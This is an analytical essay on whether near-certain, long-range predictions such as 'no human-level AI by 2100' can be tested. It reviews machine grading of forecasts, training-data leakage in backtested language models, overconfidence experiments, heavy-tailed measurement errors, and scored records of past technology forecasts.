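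Machines can therefore produce questions in large numbers, but the questions have short horizons. Chandak and colleagues let their model read news only up to a month before each question was resolved, so it was forecasting about a month ahead.

A language model could also grade old long-range predictions whose dates have passed. Muehlhauser thinks the collection he commissioned might be worth judging again with other methods. But a prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" doesn't say which accuracy score the forecaster had in mind, so a model would have to guess, as a person would. A hundred copies of the same model may all pick the same score, which would look like agreement about the forecast. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because they found it unclear how to grade them, and a good deal of old futurism is long-form.

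### When the grader makes mistakes

The expert who spent 13 minutes a question was checking the machines' answers. In the 100 questions, the machines had given two wrong answers and had answered two questions they should have cancelled because the data didn't exist. (One cancelled question depended on figures that the US government had stopped collecting during a shutdown, so the records needed to score even a three-month forecast can be missing.) From the four mistakes in this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

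Chandak and colleagues' graders had an easier task because they only had to compare a model's answer with a known one, for instance to see that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same man. Two graders agreed about 97% of the time, and a manual check found them right in at least 95% of cases.

A grader that marks 2% of correct claims as wrong can ruin even a modest test. Supporting an error rate of 1% takes 299 correct claims in a row, and this grader would mark about six of those as wrong.

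For an error rate of one in a million the problem is far worse. Let *p* be the forecaster's true error rate, *f* the chance that the grader marks a correct claim as wrong, and *m* the chance that the grader misses a claim that really is wrong. The share of claims marked wrong is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the grader marks 1% of correct claims wrong and 1% of wrong claims correct. In three million claims, a forecaster with an error rate of one in a million will make about three errors, but the grader will mark about 30,003 claims wrong. For a forecaster who errs a hundred times as often, the grader will mark about 30,294 wrong. Chance alone typically moves these totals by about 170 in either direction, so a single test can't reliably tell the two forecasters apart. The comparison also assumes that the grader's error rate is known exactly. If the grader marks 1.01% of correct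 claims wrong instead of 1%, the total rises by about 300. For a perfect record of three million claims to have a 95% chance of none being marked wrong, the grader could fail a correct claim only about once in 58 million.

People could recheck the claims that the grader marks wrong. At 13 minutes each, 30,000 claims would take one person a little over three working years, which is manageable. Careful rechecking would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find errors that the grader had missed. This would hardly matter if the grader missed 1% of errors at random, but it could be a serious problem if the grader kept missing the same kind of error.

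Bosse and colleagues found that their AI systems had trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Most of a skeptic's claims about the next century are predictions that something, such as human-level AI, will not happen, so a grader with the same habit would mark too many of them correct. Famous events are easier to check, since everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland and perhaps about human-level AI, but a list of a million claims would have to include many obscure ones.

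Using several graders helps only to a limited extent. Even if three graders each had a 1% error rate and made independent mistakes, all three would wrongly fail about three of the three million claims, as many as the forecaster's real errors. In practice, graders share mistakes. Two of the three Gemini agents had the same instructions. They disagreed with each other on 70 of the 1,499 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100.

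### Asking old models about the future

Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model to forecast events that have already happened, but the answers may be in its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify which of its knowledge is too recent. A web search limited to earlier dates can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the search only because of what happened on January 6, 2021.

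*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why even a faint memory of the outcome matters when a model is tested on past events. If leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the model's estimate without leakage to the true outcome, the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times as large. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls to (1 − *w*)² of its value without leakage. A model that moves half of the way gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer, and one that moves 30% of the way gets 51%. In the paper's model of leakage, scores improve most where the outcome surprised people and the training text covered it well. This is a problem for a test of near-certain claims, because the surprises are the errors the test is supposed to count.

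The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of it on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's training ended, so no model could have seen an answer. Four of the five models still failed, doing significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about the period close to the end of their training, which can produce the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone can't separate the two, but that a known cutoff date or a clean comparison model can. Using such references, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose scores had looked suspicious.

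A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, including ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. When it answers a question about 2013, it is forecasting 100 years ahead, and people can look up the correct answer today.

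However, it is hard to keep later text out of a model's training data. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM and several rival models about 1,744 historical events. On events after their cutoffs, the models correctly gave both the year and further details up to 0.1% of the time, and further details alone up to 0.9% of the time. Even 0.1% is a thousand times one in a million. One leak concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The filter had dated some journals by the year they began, which let later volumes through. According to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), the maker of a small Chinese model trained on texts from before 1424 later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents.

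The low leakage partly reflects poor recall. By the stricter standard, the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events from before its own cutoff, and Talkie-1930, a larger model, recalled 34.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest retrospective forecasting as a future use but didn't test it. In such a test, a bad result could just mean that the model had too little information about 1913, and a good result would reflect the model's judgment, not that of a person making claims about AI.

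### Short questions in place of long ones

Forecasters could instead answer many short-range questions, but their scores could be used to estimate long-range accuracy only if we knew how accuracy changes as the horizon grows. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped to run, provides some evidence, though most of its horizons were between one and six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as they would have been by chance. Superforecasters, the project's most accurate participants, did substantially better and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline over longer horizons, but says nobody can know from these data. Tetlock has said that in his earlier study the experts' accuracy declined toward chance at five years. Muehlhauser looked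 up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

Questions with a deadline can make forecasters seem better at predicting the near future than they are. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely on any day. If eleven months pass without one, the right forecast falls to about 6%. Forecasts become more accurate as the deadline approaches, even though forecasters' ability to predict earthquakes hasn't improved.

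The blogger niplav analyzed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, both websites for amateur forecasters, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*. The horizons ranged from a day to ten years. Later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate, but across all forecasts, horizon and accuracy were almost unrelated. The correlation between horizon and Brier score (higher is worse) was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

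A likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future. If they ask about things that change slowly, a five-year question may be easier than a one-week question about something volatile. Extending the pattern to a century is risky because even slow things have time to change over that period. niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. On the PredictionBook data, one curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. A calculation within single questions gave an average of about 10^21 years, far longer than the age of the universe.

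Another substitute is to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent, which anyone can do now. For example, the chance that something happens by 2027 can't be higher than the chance that it happens by 2028. Chandak and colleagues used such tests on questions reaching to 2028, and their training improved the model's consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. They cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy. But consistent forecasts can be badly wrong. The 2015 commenter could pass this check by giving human-level AI a one-in-two-million chance by 2060 and a one-in-a-million chance by 2100.

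## How often near-certain judgments turn out wrong

In his 2015 reply, Scott Alexander wrote that people who are 99% sure of an answer to a trivia question are wrong about 20% of the time. People who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they expect. Researchers can mark trivia answers the same day, so they can test near-certainty with quizzes but not yet with predictions about 2100.

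### Absinthe, leukemia and drowning

The best-known experiments on near-certain judgments are in *Knowing with Certainty* (Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, 1977). In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they were right. When they said 100%, they were right about 70 to 85% of the time.

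A percentage scale stops at 100, so people with a small doubt may have rounded up. The second experiment therefore asked for odds, which have no upper limit. For each of more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, participants chose the one that killed more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. The odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3:1, but accuracy hardly improved between 3:1 and 100:1. At 100:1, 27% of the answers were wrong, when about 1% should have been. At odds between 10,000:1 and 1,000,000:1, 10 to 15% were wrong, which justifies odds of only 6:1 to 9:1.

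Alexander's figure of 15% for one in 100,000 fits those results. His 5% for one in a million is half the lowest error rate in that range, so it is too low, at least for causes of death.

Participants were overconfident even after being taught about odds. Few people ever need to distinguish 10,000:1 from 1,000,000:1, and some participants in the first experiment may have written a million just to mean "very sure". The psychologists repeated the experiment after a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability, with a chart for converting one into the other. Participants still gave odds of 50:1 or more when about 4:1 was justified, and 1,000:1 when about 5:1 was.

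The psychologists also tested whether people would bet on their answers, using every answer to which a participant had given odds of at least 50:1. The participant would pay $1 for each of these answers that was wrong. For each answer, the experimenter would also draw a chip from a bag of 100 white and 2 red ones, and pay the participant $1 if it was red. Someone whose answers were right at odds of exactly 50:1 would break even on average. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play, though together they would have lost more than $140. In a final version the experimenters actually played the game, and 13 of 19 people accepted. They were wrong on 12% of the answers, and the experimenters did not collect their losses. People who accept a losing bet must believe their odds, at least roughly. But the game treated all these answers as 50:1 bets, so it didn't test whether anyone would have staked real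 money at a million to one.

A more serious objection is that the questions may have been misleading. In the United States more people die by suicide than by homicide, but homicides get more news coverage, so someone who relies on memory can be very sure of the wrong answer. If a quiz contains many such pairs, its error rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on the people answering them. Some psychologists argue that overconfidence can appear, disappear or reverse depending on which questions are chosen. Many people also get the same misleading question wrong, so their errors aren't independent.

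That objection justifies a lower error rate for typical questions, but it is less reassuring for AI forecasts, because nobody can check in advance whether "Will there be human-level AI by 2100?" is a misleading question of this kind.

Alexander's own example, which has the same weakness, comes from a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers. About 80 were at least 99.9% certain that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that there aren't. Nobody knows which group is right, but one of them must be wrong, so at least 80 of the 250 answers, or 32%, are errors. If 99.9% confidence were justified, we would expect at most 0.25 errors in 250 answers. The result can't show how the same people would do on other questions, because it covers only one.

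### Experts who find out and experts who don't

Trivia questions may also be a poor guide to how well experts judge in their own field. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities of rain, and that doctors' estimates of whether patients will survive are reasonably good. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. Financial analysts, however, significantly overestimate the growth of company earnings.

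Most of the good performers make many similar judgments and soon learn how each turned out, whereas a person who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI makes only one and may not live to see the result. Even the weather forecasters' record mostly covers probabilities like 10% or 60%, and someone can be excellent at those without being able to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million.

Engineers sometimes have to state much smaller probabilities. According to Perlmutter et al. (2024), NASA's official estimate before 1986 was one space shuttle failure in 100,000 launches, although NASA also had strong evidence against it. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight. If the estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle by then would have been one in 4,000. In all, the program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. One famous failure is a biased sample, so it helps to look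 at fields where somebody has counted every case.

### Five standard deviations

Physicists publish measurements with their uncertainties, and later, better measurements show how far off the earlier ones were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, used this history to test physicists much as Fischhoff had tested people on causes of death, and found that reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

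A range that should miss 2% of the time is still far from one in a million. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, got much closer with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up all the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two by their combined uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured values and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their standard uncertainties. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the physicists estimated their uncertainties correctly, *z* exceeds 5 about once in 1.75 million pairs. Particle physicists require the same five-sigma threshold before they take a discovery seriously.

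In Bailey's data such disagreements were common. They made up 2.0% of pairs in medical research, 2.4% in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 12% in comparisons between laboratories that had all measured the same sample. For fundamental constants such as the speed of light the figure was 7.8%, about 137,000 times the expected rate. (One bad measurement spoils every pair it belongs to. If one of ten measurements is wildly off, it spoils 9 of the 45 pairs, so the share of bad measurements may be only about half the share of bad pairs.)

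Some of the causes were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, which Bailey calls an apparent obvious mistake. Others were effects nobody had thought to check for. For five years, physicists at CERN's LEP collider measured the mass of a particle without knowing that current leaking from local electric trains was disturbing the collider's magnets.

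In fairness to the physicists, none of them claimed one-in-a-million certainty. They reported a range that should contain the true value 68% or 95% of the time, and the tiny probability appears only when someone extends the bell curve far beyond that range. But many people who quote a tiny probability have extended a model's output in the same way. Alexander mentions a group of investment bankers who put the chance of their trading strategy missing its targets in a given year at one in 10^135. The strategy missed its targets the next year, when the financial crisis hit.

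Very large disagreements were far rarer when Bailey looked only at physical standards, such as mass and length, measured by the six national laboratories that had reported the most comparisons. But large disagreements were common again when the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon. Their reliability at one kind of measurement didn't carry over to another, which suggests that a good record of predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

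### Population and energy

Projections are a closer match for forecasts about AI than measurements are, because measurements concern the present. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared two sets of old projections with what happened. One set was the United Nations' 1972 projections of national populations in 1985. The other was the US government's projections, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, of how much energy different parts of the economy would produce or use in 1990.

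Each projection had a low, middle and high figure. Nobody had said how likely the true value was to fall between the low and high figures, so Shlyakhter assumed 68%, which makes half the range equal to one standard deviation. A higher percentage would have made the forecasters look worse. He then calculated how many standard deviations each projection missed by.

Very large misses were again far more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution, even though Shlyakhter had already removed the worst. He dropped 31 of the 164 countries because of extreme errors, some of which came from unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. He also dropped 144 of the 544 energy projections (26%) because they missed by more than 100 standard deviations, which he reasoned the model's own uncertainties couldn't explain. Misses that large probably result more from absurdly narrow ranges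 than from huge errors, but such narrow ranges are themselves a sign of overconfidence.

The 1987 projections were made closer to the target date and were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often. Adding sectors together, which should let some errors cancel, didn't make such misses less common either.

Sherwin et al. (2018) point out that these energy projections describe what would happen if policies stayed the same and no major technological breakthrough occurred, and were never meant as straightforward forecasts. That excuses the energy department for some of the misses, but it doesn't excuse people who treat such projections as forecasts. A skeptic about AI has to rule out a breakthrough, which these projections only assume won't happen.

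### How thick the tails are

Shlyakhter explained the misses by supposing that forecasters underestimate their standard deviation by a factor *t* that varies from case to case. He gave *t* this distribution:

*f*(*t*) = √(2/π) · (1/*u*) · exp(−(*t* − 1)² / 2*u*²), for *t* > 1

The parameter *u* measures how much people tend to underestimate their uncertainty. If *u* is 0, everyone judges their uncertainty correctly and the errors follow the bell curve. If *u* is 1, the real standard deviation averages 1.8 times the stated one, and if *u* is 3, it averages 3.4 times. The chance of a miss of a given size is the bell curve's probability averaged over all values of *t*, the ratio of the real standard deviation to the stated one. For large misses, this chance falls roughly exponentially with size, which is much slower than under a bell curve. Physical measurements fitted a *u* of about 1, and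 population and energy projections a *u* of about 3.

In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (1994), Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues found that a triangular distribution, which some analysts use for simplicity, did even worse than the bell curve. It gives large misses a probability of zero.

Bailey's much larger collection fitted a different family of curves, the Student-t distributions, whose tails shrink more slowly still. They have a parameter ν, and far out in the tail, doubling the size of a miss divides its probability by about 2^ν. With ν near 2, as Bailey found for nuclear physics and the constants, a miss twice as large is only about four times rarer. (Shlyakhter had suggested Lévy distributions, another heavy-tailed family, as a promising alternative to his own, but Bailey found that they fitted his data much worse than Student-t curves.)

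The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to where one in a million lies:

| Error curve | Data it roughly fits | Chance of missing by more than 5 standard units | Miss that has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The usual assumption | 0.00006% | 4.9 units |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | Physical standards at six national laboratories | 0.05% | 10.5 units |
| Shlyakhter's, *u* = 1 | Physical measurements | 1.8% | 16 units |
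| Shlyakhter's, *u* = 3 | Population and energy projections | 15% | 40 units |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | Nuclear physics, fundamental constants | 3.8% | 1,000 units |

The last column is an extrapolation. A few hundred projections are enough to show that misses of 5 units are common, but not whether the chance of a miss falls to one in a million at 40 units or at 1,000. The data refute the bell curve but don't show which curve should replace it at the probabilities in dispute.

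Shlyakhter applied his curve to the risk of extreme sea-level rise. A 1989 model projected a rise of 33 centimeters by 2050, give or take 32. He reported that the chance of a rise of more than 150 centimeters was about five in a million under the bell curve and 1.8% under his own curve with *u* = 1, and he thought policy should rest on the second number. His arithmetic doesn't quite match the figures he quotes, since 150 centimeters is only 3.7 standard deviations above 33, which gives about one in 8,000 under the bell curve and 3% under his. With these corrected figures, switching from the bell curve to his raises the estimated chance about 230-fold instead of 3,400-fold.

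These corrections are averages over many studies, so a careful analysis may need a smaller correction than a careless one. Shlyakhter conceded this, but added that users can rarely get an expert opinion on each study. The corrections also apply to quantities, like a population or a mass, where errors have a size. "No human-level AI by 2100" is either true or false, so nobody can measure its error in standard deviations. But a forecaster who derives it from an estimated arrival date can use the correction. If the forecaster expects human-level AI in 2500, with a standard deviation of 80 years, 2100 is five standard deviations earlier. Under the bell curve, the chance that it arrives by 2100 is about one in 3.5 million. With the *u* of 3 that fitted population and energy, the chance is about 8%.

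### Asking for very small numbers

Even if a person's belief about AI is reasonable, the probability they give may depend on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside a tournament on existential risks. The median estimate of the chance that humans would go extinct by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about one in 15 million among those who answered in odds. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and about one in 30 million.

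Changing the format moved the first answer by a factor of 750,000, so very few people can have been reporting a settled belief. Someone with no clear idea may write a small number on whatever scale they are given, which is 1 or 2 on a percentage scale but can be one in a million on an odds scale. A percentage scale doesn't always pull people upwards, since the 2015 commenter wrote "1 in a million or less" when objecting to a menu of percentages. But he may have meant little more than "very unlikely".

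In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but it is an opinion, and the employee also said that forecasting low probabilities has been studied very little.

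Researchers can ask for small probabilities in several ways. One is to have people fill in the blank in "1 in ___", which is easier than counting the zeros in 0.0001%. Another is a visual scale with a magnifying glass that opens over the part a person clicks on. In a survey of Dutch adults about their health risks, people who used a visual scale, with or without the magnifier, gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than people who typed a number. The difference was largest among people who were bad with numbers. Fewer answers of 0% mean that people are expressing small doubts, but not that their estimates are accurate.

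A forecaster can compare events before giving a number. For example, they can judge whether human-level AI this century is more or less likely than an asteroid strike that wipes out most life, which Alexander put at one in a million per century. Several comparisons like this give an upper and a lower limit. A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* recommends comparative judgments. It also suggests testing how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving more weight to those who do it well. These methods should make forecasters more consistent with each other, but for a one-off event, there is no known answer to check whether they have also become more accurate.

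A forecaster can also split an event into steps and give each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Three steps at 1% each multiply to one in a million, and people have far more practice with 1% than with one in a million. But errors multiply too. If the right figure for each step was 3%, the answer should have been 27 in a million. If it was 10%, a plausible mistake given the quiz results, the answer should have been one in a thousand.

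### What tournaments and markets can test

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project took part in. If all of them had been near-certain, independent and correct, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their error rate at 3.4 in a million, very close to what the commenter needs.

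But the forecasters were answering the same questions. The tournament asked roughly 500 over four years, so each question accounts for well over a thousand forecasts, and when a government falls unexpectedly, the confident forecasts on that question are all wrong together. Even if the 500 questions were independent and produced no errors, the record would support an error rate no lower than about 0.6%. Only some of the questions ever had forecasts at or below 1%, so the relevant sample is smaller still. A tournament of this size is large enough to test whether events rated at 5% happen 5% of the time, but it gives only weak evidence at 1%. Supporting an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 60 times as many questions, all of them near-certain and none with a surprising outcome.

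Markets also measure small probabilities poorly because traders want a return on their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event doesn't happen within a year, and savings accounts pay 4%. Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen should pay no more than about 96 cents. If the market pays no interest on stakes, the price can therefore imply a 4% chance of an event that every trader considers impossible. Over longer horizons, the price is nearly useless as an estimate of probability. At the same interest rate, a trader in 2026 who is certain there will be no human-level AI by 2100 should pay no more than about 5.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if they are right.

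## What the record of technology forecasts shows

Several researchers have counted how many forecasts from the 1960s about the year 2000 came true. Their results for horizons of more than ten years range from 14% to 76%. The studies share the weaknesses Muehlhauser identified in his review for Open Philanthropy, such as vague wording and missing probabilities, but the forecasts they score resemble the disputed claims more than quiz questions do.

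### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely in the last third of the century. After the century ended, a panel graded the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002).

Muehlhauser (2017) describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?") to "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

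The panel gave its best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and lasers with many uses. It gave its worst to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and for long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defense. The experts agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as the satellite one, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

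Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but they wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They might have meant only that most of the items had a decent chance. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that, they expected fewer than 17 failures, but there were about 55.

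### The right event in the right year

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

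Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

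The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense by the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce. A 2012 extension by Carie Mullins made the sample much larger. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, reports that the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Again, forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The attributes still couldn't predict which individual forecasts would be accurate.

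Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, also by Mullins. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) kept the 30% rule but used only forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and added subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. About 35% succeeded, and the rate hardly changed with the length of the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond 20.

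The rule helps keep that rate flat because it allows more error as the horizon grows. The window for a correct forecast is six years wide at a ten-year horizon and 18 years wide at a 30-year horizon. Forecasters could be much worse at naming the year over longer horizons and still score the same.

Mullins found a success rate more than twice as high as Fye and colleagues' 14%, and a likely reason is the choice of documents. Open Philanthropy had picked hers partly for their analytical rigor. The rule and the added subjects don't explain the difference, because both studies used the same rule and her technology forecasts alone had a 37% success rate (47 of 128). Results varied widely even among her documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended numerical trends, got 19 of 28 forecasts right. A 1964 report from the research organization RAND, which relied almost entirely on expert opinion,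 got about one in six right. Nearly all of the expert forecasts in the sample came from that report, so its poor result may not apply to experts in general.

Mullins couldn't verify 326 of the 761 forecasts, so the overall success rate could be from 20%, if all of those failed, to 63%, if they all came true.

The 30% rule also counts an event that arrives too early as a failure. Early arrivals are the only errors that matter for someone who says there will be no human-level AI before 2100, and they weren't rare. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. One forecast in the RAND report expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. (Her researchers suspected that they had misunderstood that one.)

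### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti reported the highest score, for forecasts made in the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They left out anything too vague to judge. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be available if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available".

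Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even as an experiment. It didn't need to be in wide use, because armies often don't buy a weapon until a war makes it necessary. The judges could give partial credit, for example when a machine did only one of two predicted things.

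The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti compare it with a 30-year study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), which revisited 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had predicted that nine would happen and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Eighteen predictions are too few to establish much about accuracy in general, though the even split between positive and negative predictions is a rare strength.

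Kott and Perconti point out that their study has a serious gap, because it doesn't count technologies that arrived without anyone in their sources predicting them. A country that prepares only for the weapons on the list could do well on all 81 statements and still lose to a weapon that isn't on it. The gap also matters for claims that a technology will not arrive, because such a claim is wrong if the technology arrives unexpectedly.

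### How the definition of success changes the result

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many documents | 11 years or more | Event happens within 30% of the predicted time span | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | 10 years or more | The same | About 35% |
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 years | Panel's average rating is "Okay" or better | About 45% |
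| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 about mental health care | 30 years | Prediction that the event would or would not happen is right | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 about ground warfare | 20 to 29 years for most | A working system exists somewhere; partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a new kind of weapon for 2020, and a company demonstrated a working version in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but it fails under the 30% rule, because the window runs from 2011 to 2029. If the weapon first appears in 2025, the forecast fails Kott and Perconti's test but passes the 30% rule. If the weapon exists by 2015 but nobody buys it, the forecast passes Kott and Perconti's test but would fail one based on adoption.

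Even within a single set of data, the success rate depends on how success is defined. Of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, 59 (73%) scored above one half and 66 (81%) scored one half or more. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 statements (89%) as successes on a looser measure, which required only that the statement had pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active, whether or not the predicted system existed. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

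Someone would have to score the same forecasts both ways to find out how much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from definitions. Kahn and Wiener's book allows a rough comparison. Albright's panel accepted about 45% of the book's 100 innovations, and Mullins, using the 30% rule, accepted 12 of the 32 forecasts from the book that she could verify, or 38%. These rates are close, though the samples differ. The choice of forecasts probably explains a good part of the rest of the gap between 14% and 76%, as it seems to for the difference between Mullins's results and those of Fye and colleagues.

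### Information and physical technologies

Three of these studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright sorted the 1967 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate, but they couldn't determine why from their data.

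In Kott and Perconti's study, 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. If the two groups were alike, the chance of a gap at least this big (the *p*-value) would be 0.004 when statements that scored exactly one half are counted as correct, and 0.035 when they are counted as wrong. Statements about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that hit targets in the shooter's direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

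The division is untidy, though. The "information" group includes microwave weapons and jammers meant to destroy enemy electronics, which most people would call physical devices. The "physical" group includes scouting drones and guns that find their own targets, which depend heavily on software.

Albright's explanation is that computing, unlike human hibernation, already had a steady trend in 1967. Its capabilities were rising and its costs were falling, so a forecaster could extend both trends to see roughly which applications would become affordable. Cheaper computers also made experiments cheaper, so more people contributed and the trend continued.

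This explanation supports forecasts about things that get steadily cheaper or faster. It is less useful for a technology that needs a new idea, because there is no cost trend to extend. Still, forecasts that a technology will arrive have been right more often in computing than in other fields, so a prediction that a computing technology will not arrive goes against that record.

### Grading famous futurists

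Reviewers who have graded individual futurists disagree even more than the studies do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov came out best and Heinlein worst. In a 2022 blog post, "The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine", Karnofsky concluded that the record wasn't bad enough to justify dismissing long-range forecasting.

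Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, reached a much harsher verdict later in 2022. He reviewed predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most of these futurists had been wrong nearly all the time. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about 7% accurate, and he thought the grading behind Karnofsky's verdict was too generous.

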